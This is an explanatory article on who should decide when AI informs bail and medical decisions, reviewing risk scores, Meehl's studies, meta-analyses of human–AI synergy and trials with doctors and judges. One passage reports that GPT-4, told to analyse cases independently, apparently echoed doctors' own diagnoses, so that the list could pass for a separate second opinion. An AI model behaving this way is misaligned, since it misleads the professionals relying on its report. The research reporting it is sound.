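# Who Should Decide When AI Informs High-Stakes Decisions

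## What does it mean for a person and an AI to share a decision?

Human–AI decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to inform decisions that people used to make by deliberation. Judges see risk scores before they set bail, doctors read scans that software has already assessed, and child-services workers use a model's forecast when choosing which families to investigate. Psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about who should have the final say in such cases. Part of the difficulty is that "decide" covers several jobs that different people and machines can do.

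Bail is a useful example because the person's job and the AI's are easy to tell apart. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go home to await trial, and on what conditions. In dozens of jurisdictions, the judge first sees the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in an experiment in four Utah counties. The judge holds no hearing at this stage, but logs in to an online system and reads the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record the judge chooses to look up and, in a random share of cases, the PSA. The judge then releases the person without bail, sets a low or high cash bail, or orders jail with no option of bail.

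### Four steps in one bail order

The PSA's role is to predict. It uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and record to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

Different people design the scores and the recommendations. The Public Safety Assessment does not itself recommend release or detention, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by APPR, the project that trains courts to use the tool. Local officials write a table that turns scores into suggested conditions, and APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* advises them to fit it to their statutes, policies and resources. Two counties can therefore attach different recommendations to the same score.

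A judge makes the bail decision, but the result also depends on jails, clerks and whether the defendant can pay, so it can differ from what the judge intended. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. Some defendants there pay their cash bail and leave jail. Others, whom the judge has ordered released on a signature, stay in jail because immigration officers or another authority have asked the jail to hold them.

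The difference between predicting and recommending is the easiest to miss. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, but as Imai and colleagues point out, it does not show whether intervening would help. Two defendants could have the same score because each has a 30% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail might cut the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's unchanged or even raise it.

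Someone must also decide how much risk is too much. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) argue that no data can settle whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high. Lowering this cut-off, or decision threshold, flags more people who would not have reoffended, while raising it misses more people who will. The local committee that sets the threshold therefore makes a value judgment about each defendant before a judge opens the file and without knowing who the defendant will be.

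### What the person can check

The PSA is AI only in a loose sense. Its designers seem to have fitted an ordinary statistical model and rounded the weights to whole numbers, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in use around the world are similarly old-fashioned. Because APPR publishes the point system, a defence lawyer can recalculate the score. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) notes that the inputs and the fixed weights fully determine the score, so the errors to look for are wrong inputs. Such errors do occur, and the same paper links manual data entry to a San Francisco case in which a defendant rated low-risk went free on bail and committed a murder. Simplicity does not guarantee openness, though, since the company behind COMPAS, a rival tool that also appears to be a simple formula, releases little documentation of it.

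Users cannot check an image classifier, such as software that labels a scan as suspicious or clear, by redoing a sum. It takes in thousands of pixel values and applies a pattern learned from labelled examples. A doctor can check the result by reading the same scan, but that second opinion does not show how the software reached its output. This problem is usually called opacity. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, machine learning brings its largest gains on images, sound and text, while the evidence that it beats simple formulas at predicting crime from a handful of recorded facts is mixed. Courts may therefore lose little accuracy by insisting on a formula they can read, but hospitals might lose a good deal if they did the same for scans.

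A language model, a system that produces text in reply to text, can give a judge reasons to check, which a bare score does not. If it writes a memo on a bail case, the judge can check whether a conviction it mentions exists and whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. But the model generates those reasons too, and they may not describe how it arrived at its conclusion. The memo can also mix prediction and recommendation in one paragraph, with no visible threshold for anyone to dispute. And because the judge's questions will have shaped the memo, it is less independent of the judge than a PSA score is.

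### Names for the arrangements

Most of the evidence on who decides better compares three arrangements, which Ben-Michael and colleagues call human-alone, human-with-AI and AI-alone. In Dane County, human-alone means a judge without the PSA, and human-with-AI means a judge who has seen its recommendation. The PSA never set bail by itself there, so AI-alone is a calculation of what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation exactly.

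An override is a human decision that departs from what the AI recommended. The Dane County judge's choice differed from the recommendation in a little under 25% of the cases where the judge had seen it, and in about 30% of those where the judge had not. Only the 25% figure is an override rate, because a judge cannot override advice they never saw. The 30% figure is the baseline rate of disagreement between the judge and the formula.

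*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two terms for comparing performance. Augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI performs better than either the person or the AI alone. The paper illustrates the difference with an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This was augmentation but not synergy, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have used the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, with an equally accurate AI and the same interface, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy. Augmentation is still the more useful measure where law or ethics forbids letting the AI decide alone.

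Writers use the idea of a loop to describe a person's power to stop an AI's decisions. A person is in the loop when they must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, and on the loop when the AI acts by itself while they monitor it and can step in. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the terms to weapons. An operator is in the loop if a robot fires only on their command, and on the loop if it picks targets and fires by itself while they watch and can override it. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and it counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

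"In the loop" also covers a wide range of arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by how much the person's answer can change the output. With a route planner, for example, a driver may accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or work with the planner throughout, deciding where and when to travel before it computes anything. A bail judge sits in the middle of this scale, because the software finishes its work before the judge decides, but the judge can then choose any lawful outcome, not just veto the software's. A judge may lack the time or inclination to use that freedom, and laws differ in how much of it they require.

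### Why officials have discretion

Judges may override the PSA because they have discretion, the freedom to decide a case on its particulars instead of applying a fixed rule. According to APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a fact sheet on the Montana courts' website, the tool does not replace that discretion. It is less obvious why a legal system would want officials to have discretion.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws the standard answer from Michael Lipsky, a political scientist who wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", meaning the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. The policies they apply have vague and conflicting aims, and some of their cases are ones that no rule-writer foresaw. Suppose a county required cash bail from everyone who had missed two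 court dates. The rule would treat all these defendants alike, including one who missed both dates because she was in hospital. A judge with discretion could let her go home, but could also be lenient for a bad reason, such as a defendant's resemblance to the judge's nephew.

Officials owe everyone equal treatment under rules fixed in advance, but they also owe each person attention to the individual case. Lipsky called this an "essential paradox". The more officials fulfil one duty, the more they fall short on the other. Green finds no objective balance between the two in the literature. The public is also uneasy both about unelected officials who follow their own judgment and about officials who refuse to use any.

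A formula such as the PSA shifts the balance towards rules, because it gives the same weight to the same facts whoever the defendant is. But it cannot take account of a fact that nobody recorded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge has beyond the formula into real information missing from the data, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. These can be hard to separate in a courtroom, because the judge sees both remorse and demeanour in the defendant's face, and a judge who is confident of having seen remorse may have been swayed by demeanour. Only a comparison of results can show whether discretion improves predictions on balance.

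### Meehl's comparison

Psychologists were comparing human judgment with mechanical prediction long before AI was available. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each man and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists, who made their own forecasts, were slightly better than the count at identifying the men who would succeed on parole but much worse at identifying those who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

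In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the studies of this kind into a book. He called a prediction clinical when a person weighs the facts in their head, and statistical when a formula combines them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his finding that in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. The exception contained a statistical error, and Meehl later accepted that it should have counted as a tie. In one study, on college grades, a clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Experienced counsellors had the same two numbers, along with further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated with men's grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35; for women, the two did equally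 well. Meehl was careful not to generalise too far, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

Later work removed most of that doubt. In 2000 William Grove, David Zald and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, that covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl, summarising the project while it was under way, explain that a clear difference meant a gap like that between 50% and 60% correct. They add that the formula never had more information than the people did, and in most studies it had less. Experience and training made almost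 no difference to the experts' accuracy.

A large share of the studies were near ties. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favor because it is cheaper. That seems right for predicting college grades but less clearly right for jail decisions, where a defendant can at least argue with a judge (though not in Utah's paper review). Newer systems have not reversed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, found that the AI alone again outperformed people alone on tasks of choosing among options.

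Practitioners often told Meehl that there was no need to compare their judgment with a formula's, since they used both. He and Grove replied that this avoids the problem, because when the formula and the admissions committee disagree about an applicant, the school can act on only one forecast. Meehl's book included an early test of using both, in which fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Counsellors who had seen the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The weaker counsellors caught up with the better ones once they could consult the formula. In present terms, the study found augmentation for the weaker counsellors and no sign of synergy.

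### Accuracy, authority and answerability

Even if the formula predicts better, that does not mean it should set bail, because "who should decide" contains three questions and Meehl's evidence is relevant to only one of them.

Whether the person or the AI is more accurate can be measured, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against inferring one result from another. A tool can predict well without being more accurate than judges, and it can be more accurate than judges without improving their decisions when they use it as advice.

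Law and legitimacy determine who has the authority to decide. APPR states that the judge always makes the final decision and must base it on the law and all the evidence. It does not require the judge to be the better forecaster.

The person accountable for a decision need not be the one who has the authority to make it or the one who makes it more accurate. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* describes the judge as fully accountable, in law and in the public's eyes, for every aspect of the decision, although other people chose the tool's weights and threshold. A county could automatically release defendants the PSA rates as low-risk and hold its chief judge responsible for every release. A judge who approves every recommendation still has the authority and is still accountable, but doesn't make the decisions more accurate.

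## Do people and AI decide better together than either does alone?

On average, people decide better with an AI's help than without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. In an early example, Meehl's counsellors tended to do worse than the formula even after seeing its prediction.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks were scored differently, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI scored higher than people alone (augmentation), with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person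 scored higher than about 74% of unassisted people. But the combination scored lower on average than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, with a g of −0.23, so there was no synergy on average.

More than 95% of these systems worked roughly as bail does, with the AI advising and a person making the final choice. When the task was to choose among fixed options, there was a loss (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, g was +0.19, but that figure comes from only 34 results and is not clearly different from zero. The loss may have been fading. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

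### The 2026 update

Newer studies have not supported that hope. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released AutoAnalysis, which covers only generative AI (systems, such as language models, that produce text or images). Almost none of its studies were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

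AI agents did most of the work that researchers had done by hand in 2024. They followed citations outward from an initial set of papers, screened 15,495 titles and abstracts, picked 2,403 papers for a full reading and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from the 420 that qualified. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers. These checks were small, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

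A more serious limit is that few experimenters test the AI by itself. The synergy estimate rests on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, less than a tenth of the total, and those experiments may not be typical. When the researchers dropped eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The augmentation figure could be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. The 2024 data showed the same pattern. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict results in a particular hospital or court.

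The two analyses differ on what makes people and AI work better together. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference when the AI explained its output or when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002), and dividing the task was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031).

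The disagreement about division of labour may be due to sample size, since only three of the 2024 experiments had assigned parts of the task in advance, which is too few to detect much. The changed result for explanations is harder to account for. Language models may give better explanations than older classifiers did. But an explanation can also persuade people to follow the AI whether or not it is right, which would raise their scores whenever the AI performs better than they do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

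### Why the stronger partner matters

The difference was much larger when the 2024 analysis split the experiments by whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Augmentation, the combination's gain over people alone, was nevertheless largest where the AI was better. This is partly arithmetic, since a better AI gives people more help but is also harder for the combination to beat.

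The hotel reviews and bird photographs are a useful comparison because the AI was equally accurate on both. People working with the AI did better than either alone only on the birds, where people were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer or the AI's.

The original experiment, which Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, supports this up to a point. The researchers scripted the answers of a simulated AI and told participants, who were online workers, that it was 90% accurate. Each participant saw 30 items. The AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. Some participants saw just the AI's answers, while others also saw a warning on the difficult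 items, for example that the AI was right on only 20% of items of that type. The assisted scores of 69% on reviews and 90% on birds match those of the groups that saw warnings. Without warnings, participants did not do significantly better with the AI's help than unaided on either task.

One of the difficult groups of birds consisted of two similar woodpeckers. On these, people who saw the AI's answer without a warning did worse than people with no AI. People who were warned did about as well as those working alone, presumably because they could tell the birds apart once they looked. Warnings did not help people with the difficult hotel reviews. A participant who knew that the AI was right on only 20% of a certain type of review could have scored 80% on that type by always choosing the opposite answer, but apparently few did. The warned participants improved on hotel reviews because they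 followed the AI more often on the ordinary ones.

A third task, labelling satellite images, fits the theory less well. People alone scored about 90%, far better than the AI, but its help did not significantly raise their score. They had little room to improve, and perhaps little to learn from a less accurate AI.

### Counting good and bad overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly what synergy requires. Suppose a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, and that whenever they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision. Only disagreements can then make the combination better or worse than the AI:

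accuracy together = accuracy of the AI + share of cases with a correct override − share of cases with a mistaken override

The combination therefore beats the AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are correct. It beats the person alone only if more than half of the decisions to defer to the AI are correct. If the AI is more accurate than the person, meeting the first condition guarantees the second, so only the first needs to be checked.

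This also explains why a strong AI is hard to improve on. When a person and a stronger AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right more often, so a person who overrides it at random in these cases will be wrong more than half the time. To improve on the AI, the person has to recognize its errors well enough that most of their overrides are right.

Campagner and colleagues tested this on seven sets of medical diagnoses. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The AI was simulated in five of the sets. Synergy appeared in none of the four sets where the AI was stronger than the clinicians, and in all of the other three.

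Their counts show how good the overrides were. Radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with an AI that was right 80% of the time. They kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were right in 46% of those cases. Their initial answers had been right in 44% of all disagreements with the AI, so they chose their overrides hardly better than chance. Endoscopists judging growths in the bowel chose theirs much better. They were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When they kept their own answer over the AI's, they were right in 79% of cases, while their initial answers had been right in 58% of all disagreements.

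In the four sets without synergy, clinicians stuck to their own answer in roughly 70% to 85% of disagreements with the AI, and too often in the wrong cases. The endoscopists, who did achieve synergy, stuck to theirs in fewer than half. These counts don't fit very well with Campagner and colleagues' description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

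People can judge well when to override an AI if they have knowledge it lacks. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than either the model or unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that, on the factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Their reanalysis suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's, rather than cross-examining it to catch its mistakes. This strategy does better than either alone only while people have knowledge the model lacks, and that advantage shrinks as models gain knowledge.

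Outside quizzes, people and a language model can still do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 paper on deciding how much stock to order, people working with a language model scored 0.53 on average, about 10% above the better of the two working separately (0.48). Both the people and the model had a conventional formula's recommendation in every arrangement, so the gain was in addition to whatever the formula contributed.

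### Doctors with a language model

Some of the most careful experiments on professionals come from medicine, and an early one found no clear benefit from giving doctors AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, alongside their usual reference sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

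That 92% comes from only three runs through six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The advantage over unaided doctors was 16 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the trial rules out a large benefit to doctors from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The doctors may have gained so little because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but nobody tested these explanations.

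In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how doctors and AI worked together without changing the type of model. They wrote standing instructions for GPT-4 that made it analyse the case and produce a table of where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, with comments on each diagnosis. Seventy doctors then worked on the same six cases that Goh and colleagues had used. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while others answered first and could then revise.

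Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82% on their final answers. Doctors with only conventional resources averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87% (its median, which the paper's abstract quotes, was 90%), and neither group of doctors who used the AI differed significantly from it. The doctors clearly did better with the AI than without it (augmentation), but there is no sign that they did better than the AI alone (synergy). The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that doctors with the AI were as good as the AI alone, because the AI-alone figure is based on only 30 responses.

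The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, not from a separate control group, so some of their seven-point gain could have come from looking at the case a second time. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did not get a second look, and they beat the baseline by more. Everett and colleagues credit the new design, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials. But their doctors were also more used to such tools than those in the 2024 trial.

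Their transcripts show that the AI seems to have copied the doctor's diagnoses when the doctor answered first, although it was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor who gets such a list may take it for a second opinion when it partly repeats their own. Letting the AI go first avoids this, but the doctor may then rely too heavily on its suggestions. In either order, the AI's help can also make a doctor's answers worse. After doctors who had answered first saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

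### OpenAI's o1 against doctors

The best-known recent study compares doctors with a more capable model, OpenAI's o1, designed to work through a problem in steps before replying. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested an early version, o1-preview, on several sets of written cases that doctors had attempted in earlier studies. The model's median score on the six cases from the Goh trial was 97%, but with so few cases, its lead over doctors fell just short of statistical significance.

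The gap was much wider on five cases about how to treat and manage a patient. The human scores came from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a randomised trial with 92 doctors. The median score was 34% for doctors with conventional resources, 41% for doctors with GPT-4, 42% for GPT-4 alone, and 89% for o1-preview alone. Doctors could have more than doubled their scores by copying o1-preview's answers, but no doctor in the study worked with it, so the paper contains no evidence about augmentation or synergy with o1.

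The model had no statistically significant advantage over doctors in listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. Despite its title, the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reported no improvement over earlier models in estimating probabilities. The version published in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman" from the title and added an experiment with real patients' records.

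That experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The full version of o1 and two senior doctors in internal medicine each read each record as it stood at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other senior doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which were the AI's. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom the list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

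| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The AI's lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information, and was no longer statistically significant by the time patients were admitted. Two doctors at one hospital are weak evidence for a claim about doctors in general, and the graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. Still, the records were as untidy as they are in practice, which answers the common objection that language models do well only on cases that have been tidied up.

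### What written cases leave out

In all of these medical studies of language models, the doctor and the AI worked from the same text. Reading a record and suggesting what might be wrong is a real job, and the emergency study is decent evidence that o1 could do it at least as well as the two doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that such comparisons make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf", but it goes too far in calling the conclusions scientifically invalid. Still, the task was narrower than emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors are often deciding who needs care first, what to do immediately and whether to admit someone, and that the exact diagnosis can wait. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance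 of a large language model* that a press release had described the task as "emergency room decisions".

Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said in an interview for Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that he examines patients, hears the hesitation in their voices and calls other people for information. The models, by contrast, are good at putting together what a doctor has already collected. "AI alone" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what o1 did in Boston, because nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined those patients and decided what was worth writing down.

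The format also removes the most likely source of synergy. If correct overrides depend on knowing something the AI does not, an experiment that gives the person and the AI identical text will produce few of them. A doctor at the bedside might do better, but the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed showed that extra information doesn't guarantee better judgment. Trials with real patients could settle whether information from a physical examination improves it, and Brodeur and colleagues urgently call for such trials.

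Those trials would need newer models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI had already replaced o1 by the time the *Science* paper appeared. The agents that ran AutoAnalysis in October 2026 used GPT-6 models. A more accurate model should raise the scores of doctors who follow its advice, but it will also leave them fewer errors to correct. Some of what people now add is factual knowledge, which later models are likely to acquire. But even a much better model cannot take a patient's hesitation into account unless someone records it.

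## What happened when judges were given risk scores?

The Boston researchers could grade a list of diagnoses because they knew what each patient turned out to have. Bail decisions are harder to grade because the court learns whether a defendant would return and stay out of trouble only if the judge releases them. This is called the selective labels problem, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

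Researchers have two good ways to avoid the problem, but the leading studies using one seem to contradict those using the other. In one large city, most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have done. In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, and seeing the PSA did not clearly improve the judge's decisions.

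### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and a formula also recommends releasing 80, but only 70 people are in both groups. Of the 80 people the judge releases, 16 miss court or commit a new crime, a misconduct rate of 20%. Twelve of those 16 are among the 70 whom the formula also recommends releasing. The judge jails the other ten people the formula recommends releasing, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. If all ten would have behaved well, the formula's misconduct rate would be 15%, and if none would have, it would be 27.5%. The judge's 20% falls within that range, so it is impossible to tell from the records whether the judge or the formula did better.

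The jailed ten might not have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, because the judge may have had a good reason to jail them that the formula left out, such as a threat to a witness. Assuming that they would have behaved the same can therefore make the formula look better than it is. But without any assumption about how they would have behaved, the comparison is too uncertain to be much use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, filled the gaps in a real court's records with the most and least favourable guesses. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anything from 0% to 98%.

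One solution uses the fact that many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, according to who is on shift. Each judge sees a similar mix of people, but some judges release many more of them. These lenient judges release some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so researchers can see what happens when those people go free. The other solution is to run an experiment that randomly determines whether the judge sees the score.

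### Kleinberg's simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues took the first route in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the starting point for most later work. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. They tried a range of assumptions about how people whom even the most lenient judges jailed would have behaved if released. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. This matters because a judge who could also jail people to punish or deter might jail a low-risk person without having misjudged the risk.

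According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulated model could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. The judges had trouble with the riskiest defendants, releasing people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest.

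These gains are an upper estimate from a simulation, and the model was more sophisticated than the point systems most courts use. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. In this analysis, letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges make such mistakes was an improvement. Whether letting it decide every case was also an improvement depended on how a policymaker ranks the possible errors. Neither analysis tested what happens when a judge sees a score and can override it.

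### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that used its own points-based risk tool. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended detention for the 16% of cases with the highest risk score for new crimes. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing.

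An override doesn't have to mean that the judge disagrees about who is risky. A lenient judge might accept the tool's ranking of defendants but draw the line higher. To set such differences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 90% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 90% with the lowest scores:

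effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

A judge who differs from the tool's designers only in being more lenient scores zero. A positive score means the judge's overrides did harm. Because the release rate is fixed, the two kinds of error also rise and fall together, since each released person who goes on to offend takes the place of a jailed person who would not have.

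The missing outcomes affect the second term in the equation. To estimate it, the researchers needed the misconduct rate that would have occurred if the court had released everyone below a given score. In an invented example, judges who release 85% of this group see 13% misconduct and judges who release 95% see 14%. Extending that line to a 100% release rate gives 14.5%. The extrapolation is fairly short because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

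On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than chance. The 2.4-point and 70% figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and describe "most" judges as no better than random.

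Ten per cent of the 62 judges is about six people. Most estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify those six reliably, so a chief judge could not use the estimates to decide whose overrides to trust. The better judges were similar to the others in age, politics, experience and how often they overrode the tool, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### What the better judges knew

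The main evidence that the better judges had useful private information comes from a second model, which the researchers trained to predict the judges' own release decisions from the facts the tool used. The better judges outperformed this model, so when they departed from their usual pattern, they must have been responding to relevant information that the model lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so their departures were mostly noise. Kleinberg and colleagues had found that their judges, as a group, also did worse than a model of their own decisions.

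The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, so researchers can see part of what they responded to. Hearings were held by video and took under five minutes, and the judge rarely asked the defendant anything. The report included facts that the tool ignored, such as an out-of-state address or a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might harm someone. Weaker judges gave too much weight to the address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict a good deal. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been involved in serious violence. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health,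 drug use and what the defendant could afford.

The judges might care about some kinds of misconduct more than others, so what looks like poor prediction could be a difference in priorities. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and also with each kind weighted by its social cost. The results were similar.

It is less clear whether the better judges predict misconduct better. They were much more likely to order drug treatment or counselling as a condition of release. If those conditions work, some of the low misconduct rate among the people they released comes from helping people behave well rather than from picking people who would have done so anyway. That would still be a good reason to leave those judges some discretion, but a different reason from better prediction.

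### One judge in Dane County

The Wisconsin trial is a cleaner experiment, though much smaller. From mid-2017 to 2019, the judge received the PSA in a random selection of cases. The version published in *PNAS* in 2025 covers 1,891 first arrests. In it, Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the same human judge" with and without the score, and Harvard's news article about the study describes the results as one judge's track record. Reviews that refer to "judges" in this trial make it sound broader than it is.

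The PSA did influence the judge, as the counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues show. A signature bond means release without a deposit.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
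| **Total disagreement** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** |

Disagreement between the judge and the PSA decreased in both directions, and the changes almost cancelled out. The PSA therefore seems to have changed who got cash bail, with little effect on how many people did. The judge gave a signature bond to 705 of 943 people without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it.

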